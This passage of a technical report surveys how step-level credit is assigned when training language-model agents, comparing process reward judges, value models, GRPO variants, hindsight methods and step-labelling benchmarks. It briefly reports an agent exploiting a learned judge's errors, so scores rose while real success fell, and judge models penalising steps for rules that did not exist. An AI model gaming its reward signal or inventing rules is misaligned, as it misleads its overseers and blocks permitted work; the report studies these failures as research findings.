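- Progress: the average of [(*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁) − (*Q̂*ₜ − *Q̂*ₜ₋₁)]², multiplied by a weight β, which they set to 1.

The second penalty is for errors in the change between neighbouring steps' scores. If the judge scores two steps in a row 0.1 too high, the change between them is correct and this penalty is zero. If it scores one step 0.1 too high and the next 0.1 too low, the change is wrong by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04, compared with a promise penalty of 0.005 for each step. This trains the judge to avoid errors that would make a neutral step look helpful or harmful. When Xi and colleagues removed this penalty, performance on the agent tasks fell.

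The formula uses the difference between successive values of *Q* as the advantage. This is exact only if the world always responds to an action the same way. In the sales-report run, the failing test happened to display an evening order, and this bad luck lowered the chance of success from 0.10 to 0. The formula would attribute that drop to the agent's next action.

### Learning from complete runs

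The labels *Q̂* come from temporal-difference estimation, in which a judge learns from the changes in its own successive estimates. The change at step *t* is δₜ = *M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁. At the last step, the actual outcome replaces the judge's estimate. Without a discount for later rewards, the label for any earlier step is

*Q̂*ₜ = *M*ₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This weighting of later changes is called generalized advantage estimation, and Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If λ is 1, all the intermediate estimates cancel and the label is the outcome, which is right on average but noisy. A smaller λ gives steadier labels that rely more on the judge's current estimates, including their errors.

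Suppose the judge hasn't yet learned to give the time-zone diagnosis a low estimate. Its estimates are 0.70 after the agent reads the test file, 0.60 after the diagnosis and 0.60 after the edit. The run then fails, so the last change is from 0.60 to 0, or −0.60. The label for the diagnosis becomes 0.60 + 0.95 × 0 + 0.95² × (−0.60) = 0.06, and the judge learns to lower its estimate sharply.

By the same formula, the label for reading the test file is 0.09, so that useful step gets almost as much blame. One failed run isn't enough to tell the two steps apart. The judge also needs runs in which the agent read the file, reached the right diagnosis and succeeded. Xi and colleagues collected 16 runs per task, using settings chosen to vary them.

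They tested the judge on three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent has up to six turns to find and buy a product that fits an instruction. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid of rooms, opening doors and carrying objects. In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft by combining ingredients in the right order. During each attempt, a search procedure kept the eight most promising partial runs and tried eight next actions from each, using the judge's scores to choose. The results for a 3-billion-parameter agent were:

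| Environment | No judge | Judge trained on outcomes | Judge of promise only | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (success, %) | 48.0 | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI (average reward × 100) | 67.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft (success, %) | 36.0 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

The no-judge figures are for the better of two fine-tuned agents, which made a single attempt without search. The judge of promise was trained only on steps labeled with the outcome of their run.

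Each environment had only 90 to 100 test tasks. The gap of about 20 points on WebShop is too large to be chance, but the gap of 0.7 on BabyAI could easily be. With a half-billion-parameter agent and a smaller search, the judge of promise did slightly better on BabyAI, at 84.6 against 82.9. On TextCraft, after training on its own successful runs, that agent did just as well without any judge or search, scoring 32.9%.

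Xi and colleagues also compared their labels with labels from continuations. The continuation method used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and its judge did worse, with 70.5% against 76.0% on WebShop and 88.3 against 89.8 on BabyAI. But their continuation labels followed the hard rule, with 16 continuations from each step of a single run per task. As shown above, that rule labels a step good 81% of the time when the true chance of success is 0.1. Soft labels might have closed some of the gap.

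Temporal-difference estimation lets the developer train the judge without an environment that can be copied. The search still needs one, because it carries out several alternative actions from the same point.

### A learned value model for long tasks: GLM-5.2

Developers of large models also estimate *V* during training. A common method, GRPO, avoids a separate judge by having the agent attempt each task several times and comparing each run's outcome with the group's average. That average estimates the chance of success only at the start of the task, so every step in a run gets the same credit. An older method, PPO, trains a value model (also called a critic) to estimate the chance of success throughout the run.

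The Chinese company Z.ai returned to a value model in 2026 to train GLM-5.2, an open model for programming and other long tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, earlier GLM models used GRPO, but the new tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which were hard to average.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, the method that Z.ai used, and gives two more reasons why group comparisons work poorly for long tasks. A group can't be compared until its slowest run finishes, and by then training has already changed the agent that produced the faster runs. An agent that learns from real use will also often get only one attempt at each task, with no other attempts to compare it to.

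SAO learns from one run per task and relies on the value model's estimates to determine whether the run went better or worse than expected. A poor value model would give the agent misleading feedback at every step. Hou and colleagues train the value model on a lot of data beforehand, then update it twice for every update of the agent so that its estimates reflect the agent's current behavior. They also keep some of its layers fixed because training them made it unstable.

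Hou and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the model started at 23.0%. An improved version of GRPO raised this to 27.0%, and SAO raised it to 29.8%. They also tested the model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where it solved problems with Python. When they replaced the value model with the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 79.8%.

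One of their experiments compared a value for each whole turn with a value for each token, which bears directly on what a step judge should assess. After 400 rounds of training, the token version scored 89.8% on AIME and the turn version 87.3%. A turn can contain a long stretch of reasoning, and the mistake may be in just one sentence. In the sales-report run, a single score for a turn containing both a good observation and the wrong diagnosis would mix the two.

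Hou and colleagues don't report how much the value model contributed to GLM-5.2 itself. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai also used SAO for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, so the company evidently found the method worth keeping.

*Li²SAO* (2026) tested a reproduction without the pretrained value model, which Z.ai has not released. The reproduction lagged well behind GRPO early in training. GRPO remained better on single-turn reasoning tasks, but the value-based method was better on multi-turn agent tasks. The paper proposes using group comparisons until the value model is good enough to replace them. These results suggest that a value model is most useful on long agent tasks, where a single credit for the whole run gives the least information about each step.

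### Whose chance of success?

*V* depends on which agent continues from the prefix. Suppose a stronger agent takes over just after the time-zone diagnosis, checks a few more missing orders before editing anything, and succeeds 80% of the time. The prefix hasn't changed, but its value is now 0.80 instead of 0.10, which would make a bad step look harmless. A weaker agent might take over after the correct diagnosis and still fail because it can't write the repair, which would make a good step look useless.

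This causes trouble when developers use the chance of success as a label for correctness. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did so at first while building a judge at Alibaba, as they describe in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They labelled each step in 860,000 solutions using eight continuations. They then trained a second judge on the same solutions with another model's verdicts on each step, and a third on about 264,000 solutions with human labels from the OpenAI project described earlier.

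| Source of step labels | Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench score) | Choosing one of eight solutions (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Another model's verdicts | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The second column reverses the order of the first. The judge that learned from continuations was the worst at finding errors and the best at choosing solutions with right answers. The differences in the second column are small, and taking the most common answer did better than any judge, at 66.2%. But the pattern is what one would expect if continuations measure the chance of a right answer and human labels measure correctness.

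Continuation labels were weakest on hard problems. On the easiest set in ProcessBench, the continuation judge scored 74.0, against 68.2 for the human-label judge. On the hardest set, the continuation judge scored 19.8 against 44.3 and wrongly found an error in nearly half of the fully correct solutions. One likely reason is that the model writing the continuations often failed on these problems even when it started from correct steps.

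Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the other model put the error in the same place, which removed about 60% of the data. The judge trained on the rest found errors much better than the one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the other model's verdicts.

They treat a right answer reached from a wrong step as noise. That is fair if the aim is to find false statements. But if the aim is to forecast whether this agent will succeed, a high value after a wrong step can be accurate, because the agent may well correct the mistake. Their evidence counts against using *V* as a measure of correctness, but not against using it as a forecast.

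However, a forecast goes out of date when the agent changes, and people usually train a judge in order to change the agent. Choudhury limits how far each round of training can move his agent from the one whose runs the judge was trained on, because the judge's estimates are reliable only near that agent's behaviour. This wasn't always enough. With a judge trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate reached 82% and then fell to 70% as training continued, while the judge's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several judges on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the agent began to exploit their errors. All their scores rose together, and only the outcomes of finished runs revealed the decline.

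## Third view: credit should wait until runs have finished

If the decline of Choudhury's agent could be seen only in finished runs, there is a case for letting outcomes decide a step's credit. On this view, the developer lets the agent finish, checks whether it succeeded, and only then works out which steps deserve credit, so nobody needs to forecast how a run will end.

The end of a run also brings evidence that nobody had earlier. The time-zone diagnosis fitted everything the agent had read, and only the failed tests counted against it. Looking back can also be easier than looking ahead. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, point out that one action can lead to many futures, while only a few past actions may explain a particular future. If the last day's orders reappear in the sales report, an edit to the date filter is the obvious explanation.

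But an outcome is only as reliable as the check behind it. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) warn in *SWE-TRACE* that software tests can give different results when repeated, and that incomplete tests can accept a repair that doesn't solve the problem.

### GRPO: the same credit for every step

One way to use finished runs is to compare many of them, as GRPO does. The name stands for group relative policy optimization, and each run *i* in a group of attempts at the same task gets the credit

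*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ,

where *R*ᵢ is its outcome, μ is the group's average outcome and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcomes vary. Every step in the run receives this same number. Training makes steps with positive credit more likely and steps with negative credit less likely.

Suppose two of eight runs succeed. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each step of a successful run gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each step of a failed run gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

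If these were eight attempts at the sales-report task, a run that read the test file and then adopted the time-zone theory would probably be among the failures. GRPO would give the same −0.58 to the reading, the diagnosis, the edit and the test. Reading the file raised the agent's chance of success by 0.20, but training on this run would make the agent less likely to read it again.

Over many runs, such errors tend to cancel. The agent's overall chance of success is 0.50, so in a very large group each success gets +1 and each failure −1. Runs that start with the test file succeed 70% of the time, so that step's average credit is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Runs that go straight to the code average −0.4. The +0.4 equals the step's advantage of 0.20 divided by σ, which is 0.5 here, so on average GRPO credits this step correctly.

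Eight runs are often too few to show which first step is better. If four start with the test file and four go straight to the code, the comparison is tied 14% of the time and favours the wrong choice 6% of the time. These figures assume a large effect, and smaller effects need far more runs.

GRPO also misjudges later steps because it compares every step with the agent's chance of success at the start of the task. In the large group, the clean edit based on the time-zone theory gets an average credit of −0.8, although its advantage is zero, because GRPO also penalises it for the diagnosis before it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a misaligned baseline in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The baseline adds noise, but it doesn't favour one action over another at the same point because it shifts the credit of all of them equally.

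Developers compensate for the noise by using many runs. In experiments on simulated household tasks and shopping, Tan and colleagues used 16 tasks with eight runs each in every round of training, for a total of 19,200 runs over 150 rounds. A simulator can supply that many runs easily, but they are harder to collect when each task takes an agent several hours.

More runs don't help if they all end the same way, because each outcome then equals the group's average and every step gets zero credit. In a group of eight attempts, an agent with a 10% chance of success fails all of them 43% of the time, and one with a 2% chance does so 85% of the time. Under GRPO, an agent therefore often learns nothing from the tasks that are hardest for it.

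### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get credit for individual steps from the same finished runs. Attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as a page of search results or a room in a simulated house. The method, GiGPO, collects all the actions the agent took from that state and compares what followed.

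For each action, GiGPO takes the reward at the end of the run and reduces it by a fixed factor for every step between the action and the end. It then subtracts the average of these reduced rewards for all actions taken from the same state. GiGPO adds the resulting step-level credit to the ordinary GRPO credit for the run.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, the simulated online shop described earlier. In one run, the agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, the agent clicks "Next Page" on the same results page and never finds the product. Suppose the successful run has four steps, the reward is 1 and the factor is 0.95:

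| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the first item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Opens the second item | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Clicks "Next Page" | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The order is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit. It ranks below the right click only because it came two steps earlier. Harutyunyan and colleagues object to using time as a stand-in for relevance in this way, because a decision made early in a run can matter more than anything after it. With more runs, the wrong click's credit would also reflect the attempts in which the agent never went back.

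The comparison needs no extra runs, so it adds only about half a second to a training round of about six minutes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks to 90.8%, from 77.6% with GRPO.

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states appeared more than once within a group, though many of the early repeats came from an untrained agent going in circles. When no states recur, as will often happen in programming, the step-level credit is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser match for search agents, treating two searches as the same if they retrieve largely the same documents.

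Runs that reach the same page may also differ in what the agent has already tried. One agent may be seeing the results page for the first time, while another has already ruled out half the items on it. According to Zhang, comparing recorded actions requires that the agent sometimes take each action from the matched state, and that nothing left out of the match influence both the agent's choice and the outcome. An agent's memory of what it has already tried can easily violate the second condition.

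### Mixing credit for the run and the step

GiGPO combines the two kinds of credit in the same proportion at every step. Credit for the whole run is crude, while credit from a matched state may rest on only two or three examples. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GACA, that varies the proportion:

credit = (1 − λ) · (run-level credit) + λ · (step-level credit), with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25*c*, 1).

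Here *c* measures how unlikely the agent's response was, by its own probabilities, compared with the average response in that run. An average response has *c* = 1 and λ = 0.75. At *c* = 2 or more, only the step-level credit counts.

The idea is that an improbable response often marks a point where the agent could have done something else. A check on 32 tasks compared a more surprising point in a run with a less surprising one. Two fresh responses led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising point and 10.4% of the time at the other. In the sales-report run, the agent had a one-in-four chance of making the time-zone diagnosis and was certain to make the edit after it, so GACA would probably rely more on step-level credit for the diagnosis than for the edit. But surprise doesn't measure how much a choice matters, because an agent can be confident and wrong.

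The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld with different ways of setting λ:

| How λ was set | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Run-level credit only (λ = 0) | 85.9% |
| Step-level credit only (λ = 1) | 84.6% |
| Fixed at 0.5, the best fixed mixture tested | 93.1% |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 92.4% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the steps of each run | 88.5% |

Mixing the two kinds of credit clearly helps. The case for adapting the mixture is weaker, because each figure averages three evaluations rather than three training runs. The agent with shuffled weights did four points worse than the one with λ fixed at 0.75, even though the shuffled weights also average about 0.75. Either misplaced weights do harm or results vary by several points from one training run to the next. If results vary that much, GACA's lead of 3.8 points over the best fixed mixture could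 also be partly chance.

### Reading a run backwards

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from the outcome and ask how relevant each earlier action was to it. If an action is more common among successful runs than the agent's usual behaviour would predict, it probably helped. For an outcome of 1 or 0, the ratio for success is

ρ = P(*a* | *h*, *R* = 1) / π(*a* | *h*) = *Q*(*h*, *a*) / *V*(*h*).

The top of the first fraction is the probability of action *a* among runs that pass through prefix *h* and go on to succeed. The bottom is the agent's usual probability of taking that action. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for reversing conditional probabilities, gives the second fraction, as Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) show in *TREEHCA*. The advantage is then *V* · (ρ − 1). In the sales-report run, this gives:

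| Step | Usual probability | Probability among successes | ρ | *V* before × (ρ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the test file | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 | +0.20 |
| Adopts the wrong diagnosis | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.14 | −0.60 |
| Makes a clean edit based on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column matches the advantages given at the start of the report. With perfect information, looking back gives the same answer as forecasting, so hindsight is worth using only if it makes that answer easier to estimate.

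Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a formula for crediting an action in one finished run:

credit = *R* · (1 − π(*a* | *h*) / P(*a* | *h*, *R*)).

One in ten runs that adopt the time-zone diagnosis still succeeds. In that run, the diagnosis gets a credit of 1 − 0.25/0.036, or about −6, because successful runs rarely contain it. The nine failed runs contribute zero, so the average is about −0.6, which is the correct advantage. GRPO would reward every step in the successful run, including the diagnosis.

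Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the approach on small artificial problems, averaging 100 repetitions of each. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, but several steps with irrelevant random rewards came between them. A method based on which actions made the final state more likely could exclude those random rewards, and it performed best as they grew. A method based only on the total reward did no better than an ordinary one, because the total included all the noise. They left open whether hindsight would work on larger problems.

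### HCAPO: a language model as its own hindsight judge

A language model can write too many different actions for anyone to count how often each one appears in successful runs. Tan and colleagues estimate that frequency with the agent's own model. After a successful run, their method, HCAPO, adds the final state to the prompt for each earlier step and measures the probability the model now assigns to the action the agent took. This takes about 8% of training time because the model only scores existing text.

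HCAPO divides each step's score by the average score in that run and keeps the result between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies the discounted reward by this number, puts the result on a common scale and adds it to the GRPO credit. If the hindsight part is negative in a successful run, HCAPO sets it to zero, so that a doubtful score doesn't lower the credit for a step that may have helped.

The table gives success rates, in percent, for two sizes of the same model. It includes PPO, the older method with a value model, for comparison.

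| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO without dividing by σ | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

HCAPO clearly beats GRPO, but it performs only about as well as GiGPO. Tan and colleagues compare it only with the version of GiGPO that divides by σ. The other version does better than HCAPO on WebShop with the larger model.

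GACA's figures are not directly comparable. Its 1.5B agent trained on ALFWorld for up to 300 rounds and scored 92.2% after 150. Differences in software also affect scores. The same 1.5B model trained with GiGPO scores 86.7% on ALFWorld in the original paper, while later papers give 90.9% and 93.3% from newer experiments. A lead of a few points over a figure copied from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

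HCAPO also departs from the theory behind it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE* that HCAPO never measures how probable an action was before the model knew the outcome. An action that was obvious all along gets a high score, even if it made no difference.

For example, suppose that in a simplified successful run the agent reads the test file, finds the faulty date filter, edits it and runs the tests. Suppose also that it is certain to take the last two steps once it has the right diagnosis. The true ratios are 1.40, 1.29, 1 and 1. Even if the model's hindsight probabilities were perfect, at 0.70, 0.96, 1 and 1, dividing them by their average would give 0.76, 1.05, 1.09 and 1.09. Reading the test file was the most helpful step by the true ratio, but it gets the lowest score.

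Tan and colleagues saw something similar in ALFWorld. The model readily scored cleaning an object as useful, but it sometimes gave low scores to going to the right place or opening a container beforehand. They then averaged each step's credit with that of the next step. This raised the larger model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the smaller one's only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi score each action with and without knowledge of the outcome, use the ratio of the two scores as a hindsight weight, and then compare actions taken from the same state. Their 1.5B agent reached 96.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. But they note that a failed run has a reward of zero, which stays zero whatever weight it is multiplied by. The weights therefore can't identify the useful steps in a failed run, where GRPO does the most harm by blaming every step equally.

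After a failed run has finished, Mukherjee and colleagues' method looks for a step after which the model assigned a lower probability to the correct answer. It returns to the point just before that step, tries other continuations and compares the outcomes. This requires a known answer and an environment that the developer can restore to that point.

### SWE-TRACE: ranking completed runs

Han and colleagues, who train agents to repair software, also score runs only after the runs finish. A model first writes a rubric for each task, covering the files that should matter, the kind of edit to expect, a sensible order of work and a reasonable number of steps. A judge then gives the completed run a score *s* between 0 and 1.

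They chose whole runs because their training data had pairs of runs with the better one labelled, but no human labels for steps. A judge of the whole run can also consider how searching, editing and testing fit together. For example, reading twelve files may be reasonable if the agent then makes the right edit.

The score supplements the test results. With a constant *g* between ½ and 1, the reward is

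- (1 − *g*) · *s* if the tests fail, and
- *g* + (1 − *g*) · *s* if they pass.

If *g* is 0.7, failed runs score between 0 and 0.3 and successful ones between 0.7 and 1, so a failed run can never outrank a successful one, however good it looks. But failed runs now differ in score, so the agent can still learn something from a group in which every run fails.

This puts a lot of trust in the judge, because GRPO then divides by σ. Suppose all eight runs fail, and the judge gives four of them 0.4 and the other four 0.5. After the division, the credits are −1 and +1, the same as if half the runs had succeeded, even though the difference in rubric scores was small and possibly mistaken.

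The rubric helped a little on the 500 software faults of SWE-Bench Verified. It raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 61.1% to 63.5%, or 12 more repairs, and cut the number of tokens by about a tenth. The method still gave every step in a run the same credit, so it can reward a more orderly run without identifying the step that made it better.

### When knowing the result distorts the verdict

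People judge decisions differently once they know how things turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a set of five experiments with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions and gambles that other people had made under uncertainty, together with the results. They knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the result was good. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their own ratings anyway.

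Using the outcome is sometimes justified. Suppose a judge thinks an agent's first step is equally likely to be one that leads to success 70% of the time or one that does so 30% of the time. A success should raise the judge's confidence that it was the better step from 50% to 70%, and a failure should lower it to 30%. But if the judge already knows the step's odds of success, one more outcome shouldn't change the judge's assessment of it. The students were close to that position, since they knew everything the decision-maker had known.

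The question the judge has to answer also matters. The failed tests are good evidence that the time-zone diagnosis was false and hurt the run, but weak evidence about whether it was reasonable given what the agent had read. A judge asked only whether the diagnosis was "good" may let its view on one point affect its view on the other.

Model judges may well have the same bias, because they learned from human writing. Tan and colleagues show their model the successful ending but don't test whether this makes it rate the earlier steps too highly. A proper test would give a judge the same steps and information twice and change only the result, as Baron and Hershey did. Comparing a judge that sees the prefix with one that sees the whole run is not enough, because the second judge has more evidence as well as the result.

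### What waiting costs

Credit assigned after a run can't prevent a harmful step during that run. It may make the next agent more careful with refunds or non-refundable tickets, but it doesn't recover the money already lost.

Waiting for a run to finish also wastes work if the run was already going badly, so Han and colleagues wait only during training. When their agent is in use, the same judge scores several proposed actions at each step, before the agent carries one out. This raised the 30-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2% and took an average of 36.5 minutes per task. Letting several runs finish and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes.

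## How often step verdicts and outcomes disagree

A judge that picks an agent's next action must do so before anyone knows the outcome, so it matters how often step verdicts and outcomes disagree. Published rates range from under 4% to over 60%, and much of that range comes from researchers using "disagreement" for three different comparisons.

In the sales-report run, a model judge might praise the tidy edit while a human annotator marks it wrong because it rests on a false diagnosis. A better judge would agree with the annotator. The annotator might also mark the reading of the test file as correct, although the run failed. That label disagrees with the outcome, but neither is wrong, because a failed run can contain good steps. The judge might also read the whole run and conclude that the agent had repaired the report, although the outcome check marked the run as failed. In that case, either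 the judge or the check is wrong.

### A thousand runs with every step labelled

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has data on all three comparisons. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, 50 from each of four existing test sets, which gave 1,000 runs and 8,509 steps. The test sets are HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research questions that call for web searches and files), BFCL (long sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (simulated customer-service conversations).

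Human experts gave each step one of three labels:

- +1 if the step was correct and clearly advanced the task.
- 0 if it was reasonable but had little or no clear effect, such as a redundant plan or a request to a valid web address that failed.
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Examples are misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without a real change.

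Under an error-propagation rule, once a step gets −1, every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something that doesn't depend on it.

Two experts labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.767 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of steps. The experts settled their disagreements by discussion. They could consult official solutions and the labels of three language models, which might have swayed them, but their final labels matched the models' on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' help and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

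Annotators and judges both saw the complete run. The judges were instructed to avoid hindsight and use only what the agent knew at each point. But under another instruction, a false statement can get 0 instead of −1 if nothing later relies on it, and a judge can check that only by reading the later steps. The scores therefore measure judgment made with hindsight, and a judge working during a run would have less information.

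### Correct steps in failed runs

The labels compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Task set | Outcome | Runs | Steps per run | Correct | Neutral | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Success | 161 | 2.7 | 82.3% | 3.7% | 14.0% |
| HotpotQA | Failure | 89 | 5.2 | 25.5% | 9.9% | 64.6% |
| GAIA | Success | 83 | 4.0 | 80.9% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| GAIA | Failure | 167 | 7.8 | 27.1% | 10.2% | 62.6% |
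| BFCL | Success | 102 | 11.5 | 91.8% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BFCL | Failure | 148 | 9.6 | 64.3% | 3.9% | 31.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Success | 126 | 12.6 | 89.3% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| τ²-Bench | Failure | 124 | 15.8 | 47.3% | 4.7% | 48.0% |

Weighted by number of steps, these rows show that about 8% of the steps in successful runs are incorrect and about 45% of the steps in failed runs are correct. Success is therefore fairly good evidence that any given step in the run was correct, but failure is only weak evidence that a step was wrong. If every step were labeled with its run's outcome, as in plain GRPO, about 30% of steps would get the opposite of the annotators' label.

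The mathematics results of Xie and colleagues, described earlier, lean the same way.

The propagation rule turns one uncorrected mistake into a string of −1 labels. An agent that goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and never notices gets seven −1s, just as if it had made seven separate mistakes. The table therefore can't support Fan and colleagues' conclusion that runs fail through an accumulation of mistakes rather than a single bad step.

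The rule also gives agents that give up early a higher share of correct steps. Suppose two agents make the same mistake at step 5 and never correct it. One stops after step 6, so four of its six steps are correct, or 67%. The other keeps trying until step 20, and only 20% of its steps are correct. In the data, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the smallest of the five agents, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to quit on hard tasks. Comparing agents by this share would favor those that quit over those that keep trying and might recover.

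Part of the gap between successful and failed runs may also come from differences between the tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, on programming tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. Failed runs were longer overall partly because agents fail more often on tasks that take longer. The table above also mixes easy and hard tasks.

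### How well judges match the annotators

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. One score is the share of step labels that a judge matched. The other is the share of runs in which it found the same first error as the annotators, or agreed that there was none. Some of the results, averaged over the four task sets, were:

| Judge | Step labels matched | First error matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
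| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

How these models compare with two crude rules matters more than their ranking, because the models are no longer current. Labelling every step +1 after a success and −1 after a failure would match about 66% of the labels, and half of the 20 judges did worse. On BFCL, calling every step correct would match about 77%, and 17 of the judges did worse. Both percentages are estimates from the table of labels and outcomes, but they show that a judge with 70% step accuracy may be only slightly better than a crude rule, or even worse.

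Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps in general, because once a mistake has spread, a judge can recognise that later steps are bad without locating the original mistake. Longer runs make it harder still. On the longest quarter of runs in each task set, judges' agreement was 4 to 13 points lower on step labels and 11 to 22 points lower on first errors.

Judges also leaned toward +1 for every kind of step. Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges usually mistook them for correct ones. Whether a search was useful often depends on whether the agent uses the result later. Some judges instead marked down good steps for breaking rules that did not exist.

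Some of the disagreement comes from labelling conventions. For example, the benchmark gives +1 to an opening greeting and to any step that follows a user's specific request, even if the step strays from the overall goal. In one experiment, training on 800 of the labelled runs raised a model's agreement with the labels on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. The model may have become better at spotting bad steps, but it will also have learned how the annotators apply these rules.

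### Rare errors in CUAStepBench

About 500 of the 5,634 labelled steps in CUAStepBench, the benchmark in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), are wrong, or 9%. The benchmark has 278 runs in which agents operate computers and phones through the screen, using 177 applications. An annotator labelled the steps as right or wrong and checked each label twice. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty result, so a detour that the agent recovers from counts as right.

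Applying that definition requires the whole run, which the judges also have. Wan and colleagues also deliberately chose hard cases, keeping runs for which an early version of their own judge found little convincing evidence of either success or failure.

Their judge, SeekJudge, splits the work among four roles. One describes what changed on the screen at each step, and another names the button or field that each click hit. A third builds an account of the run from these notes and can query the fourth about details of single screenshots, for up to eight rounds. SeekJudge then puts every step into one of nine classes, three of which count as errors.

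With so few errors, accuracy would be a useless score, so Wan and colleagues use F1. This combines precision *P*, the share of flagged steps that are really wrong, with recall *C*, the share of wrong steps that the judge flags:

F1 = 2*PC* / (*P* + *C*).

The best step-level result was an F1 of 45.7%, from a version of SeekJudge built on two large models. Its precision was 48.7% and its recall 43.0%. It found about 215 of the roughly 500 wrong steps and mistakenly flagged about 225 correct ones. Its accuracy works out at 91%, the same as a judge that never flags anything would get. Without the questions about screenshots, its F1 fell to 38.7%.

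A few of those false alarms may occur because SeekJudge counts a pointless repeat of an earlier action as an error, while the annotators' rule counts it as one only if it does harm.

The same version of SeekJudge scored 74.9% when it judged whether whole runs had succeeded. An independent expert who judged the runs without seeing the labels scored 82.2%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the step scores, because about half of the runs succeeded while only one step in eleven was wrong, and rare errors are harder to flag precisely. No second person labeled the steps independently, so it is unclear how well an expert would do on them.

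### Progress and completion in OSWorld-Pro

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) divides each of 305 computer tasks into subgoals that the agent must complete in order, 9.2 on average. For every step, an annotator answered four questions rather than judging whether the step was good: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible in this environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels. Reviewers labelled the same runs independently before seeing the annotators' work, and agreement between the two (kappa) ranged from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the targeted subgoal.

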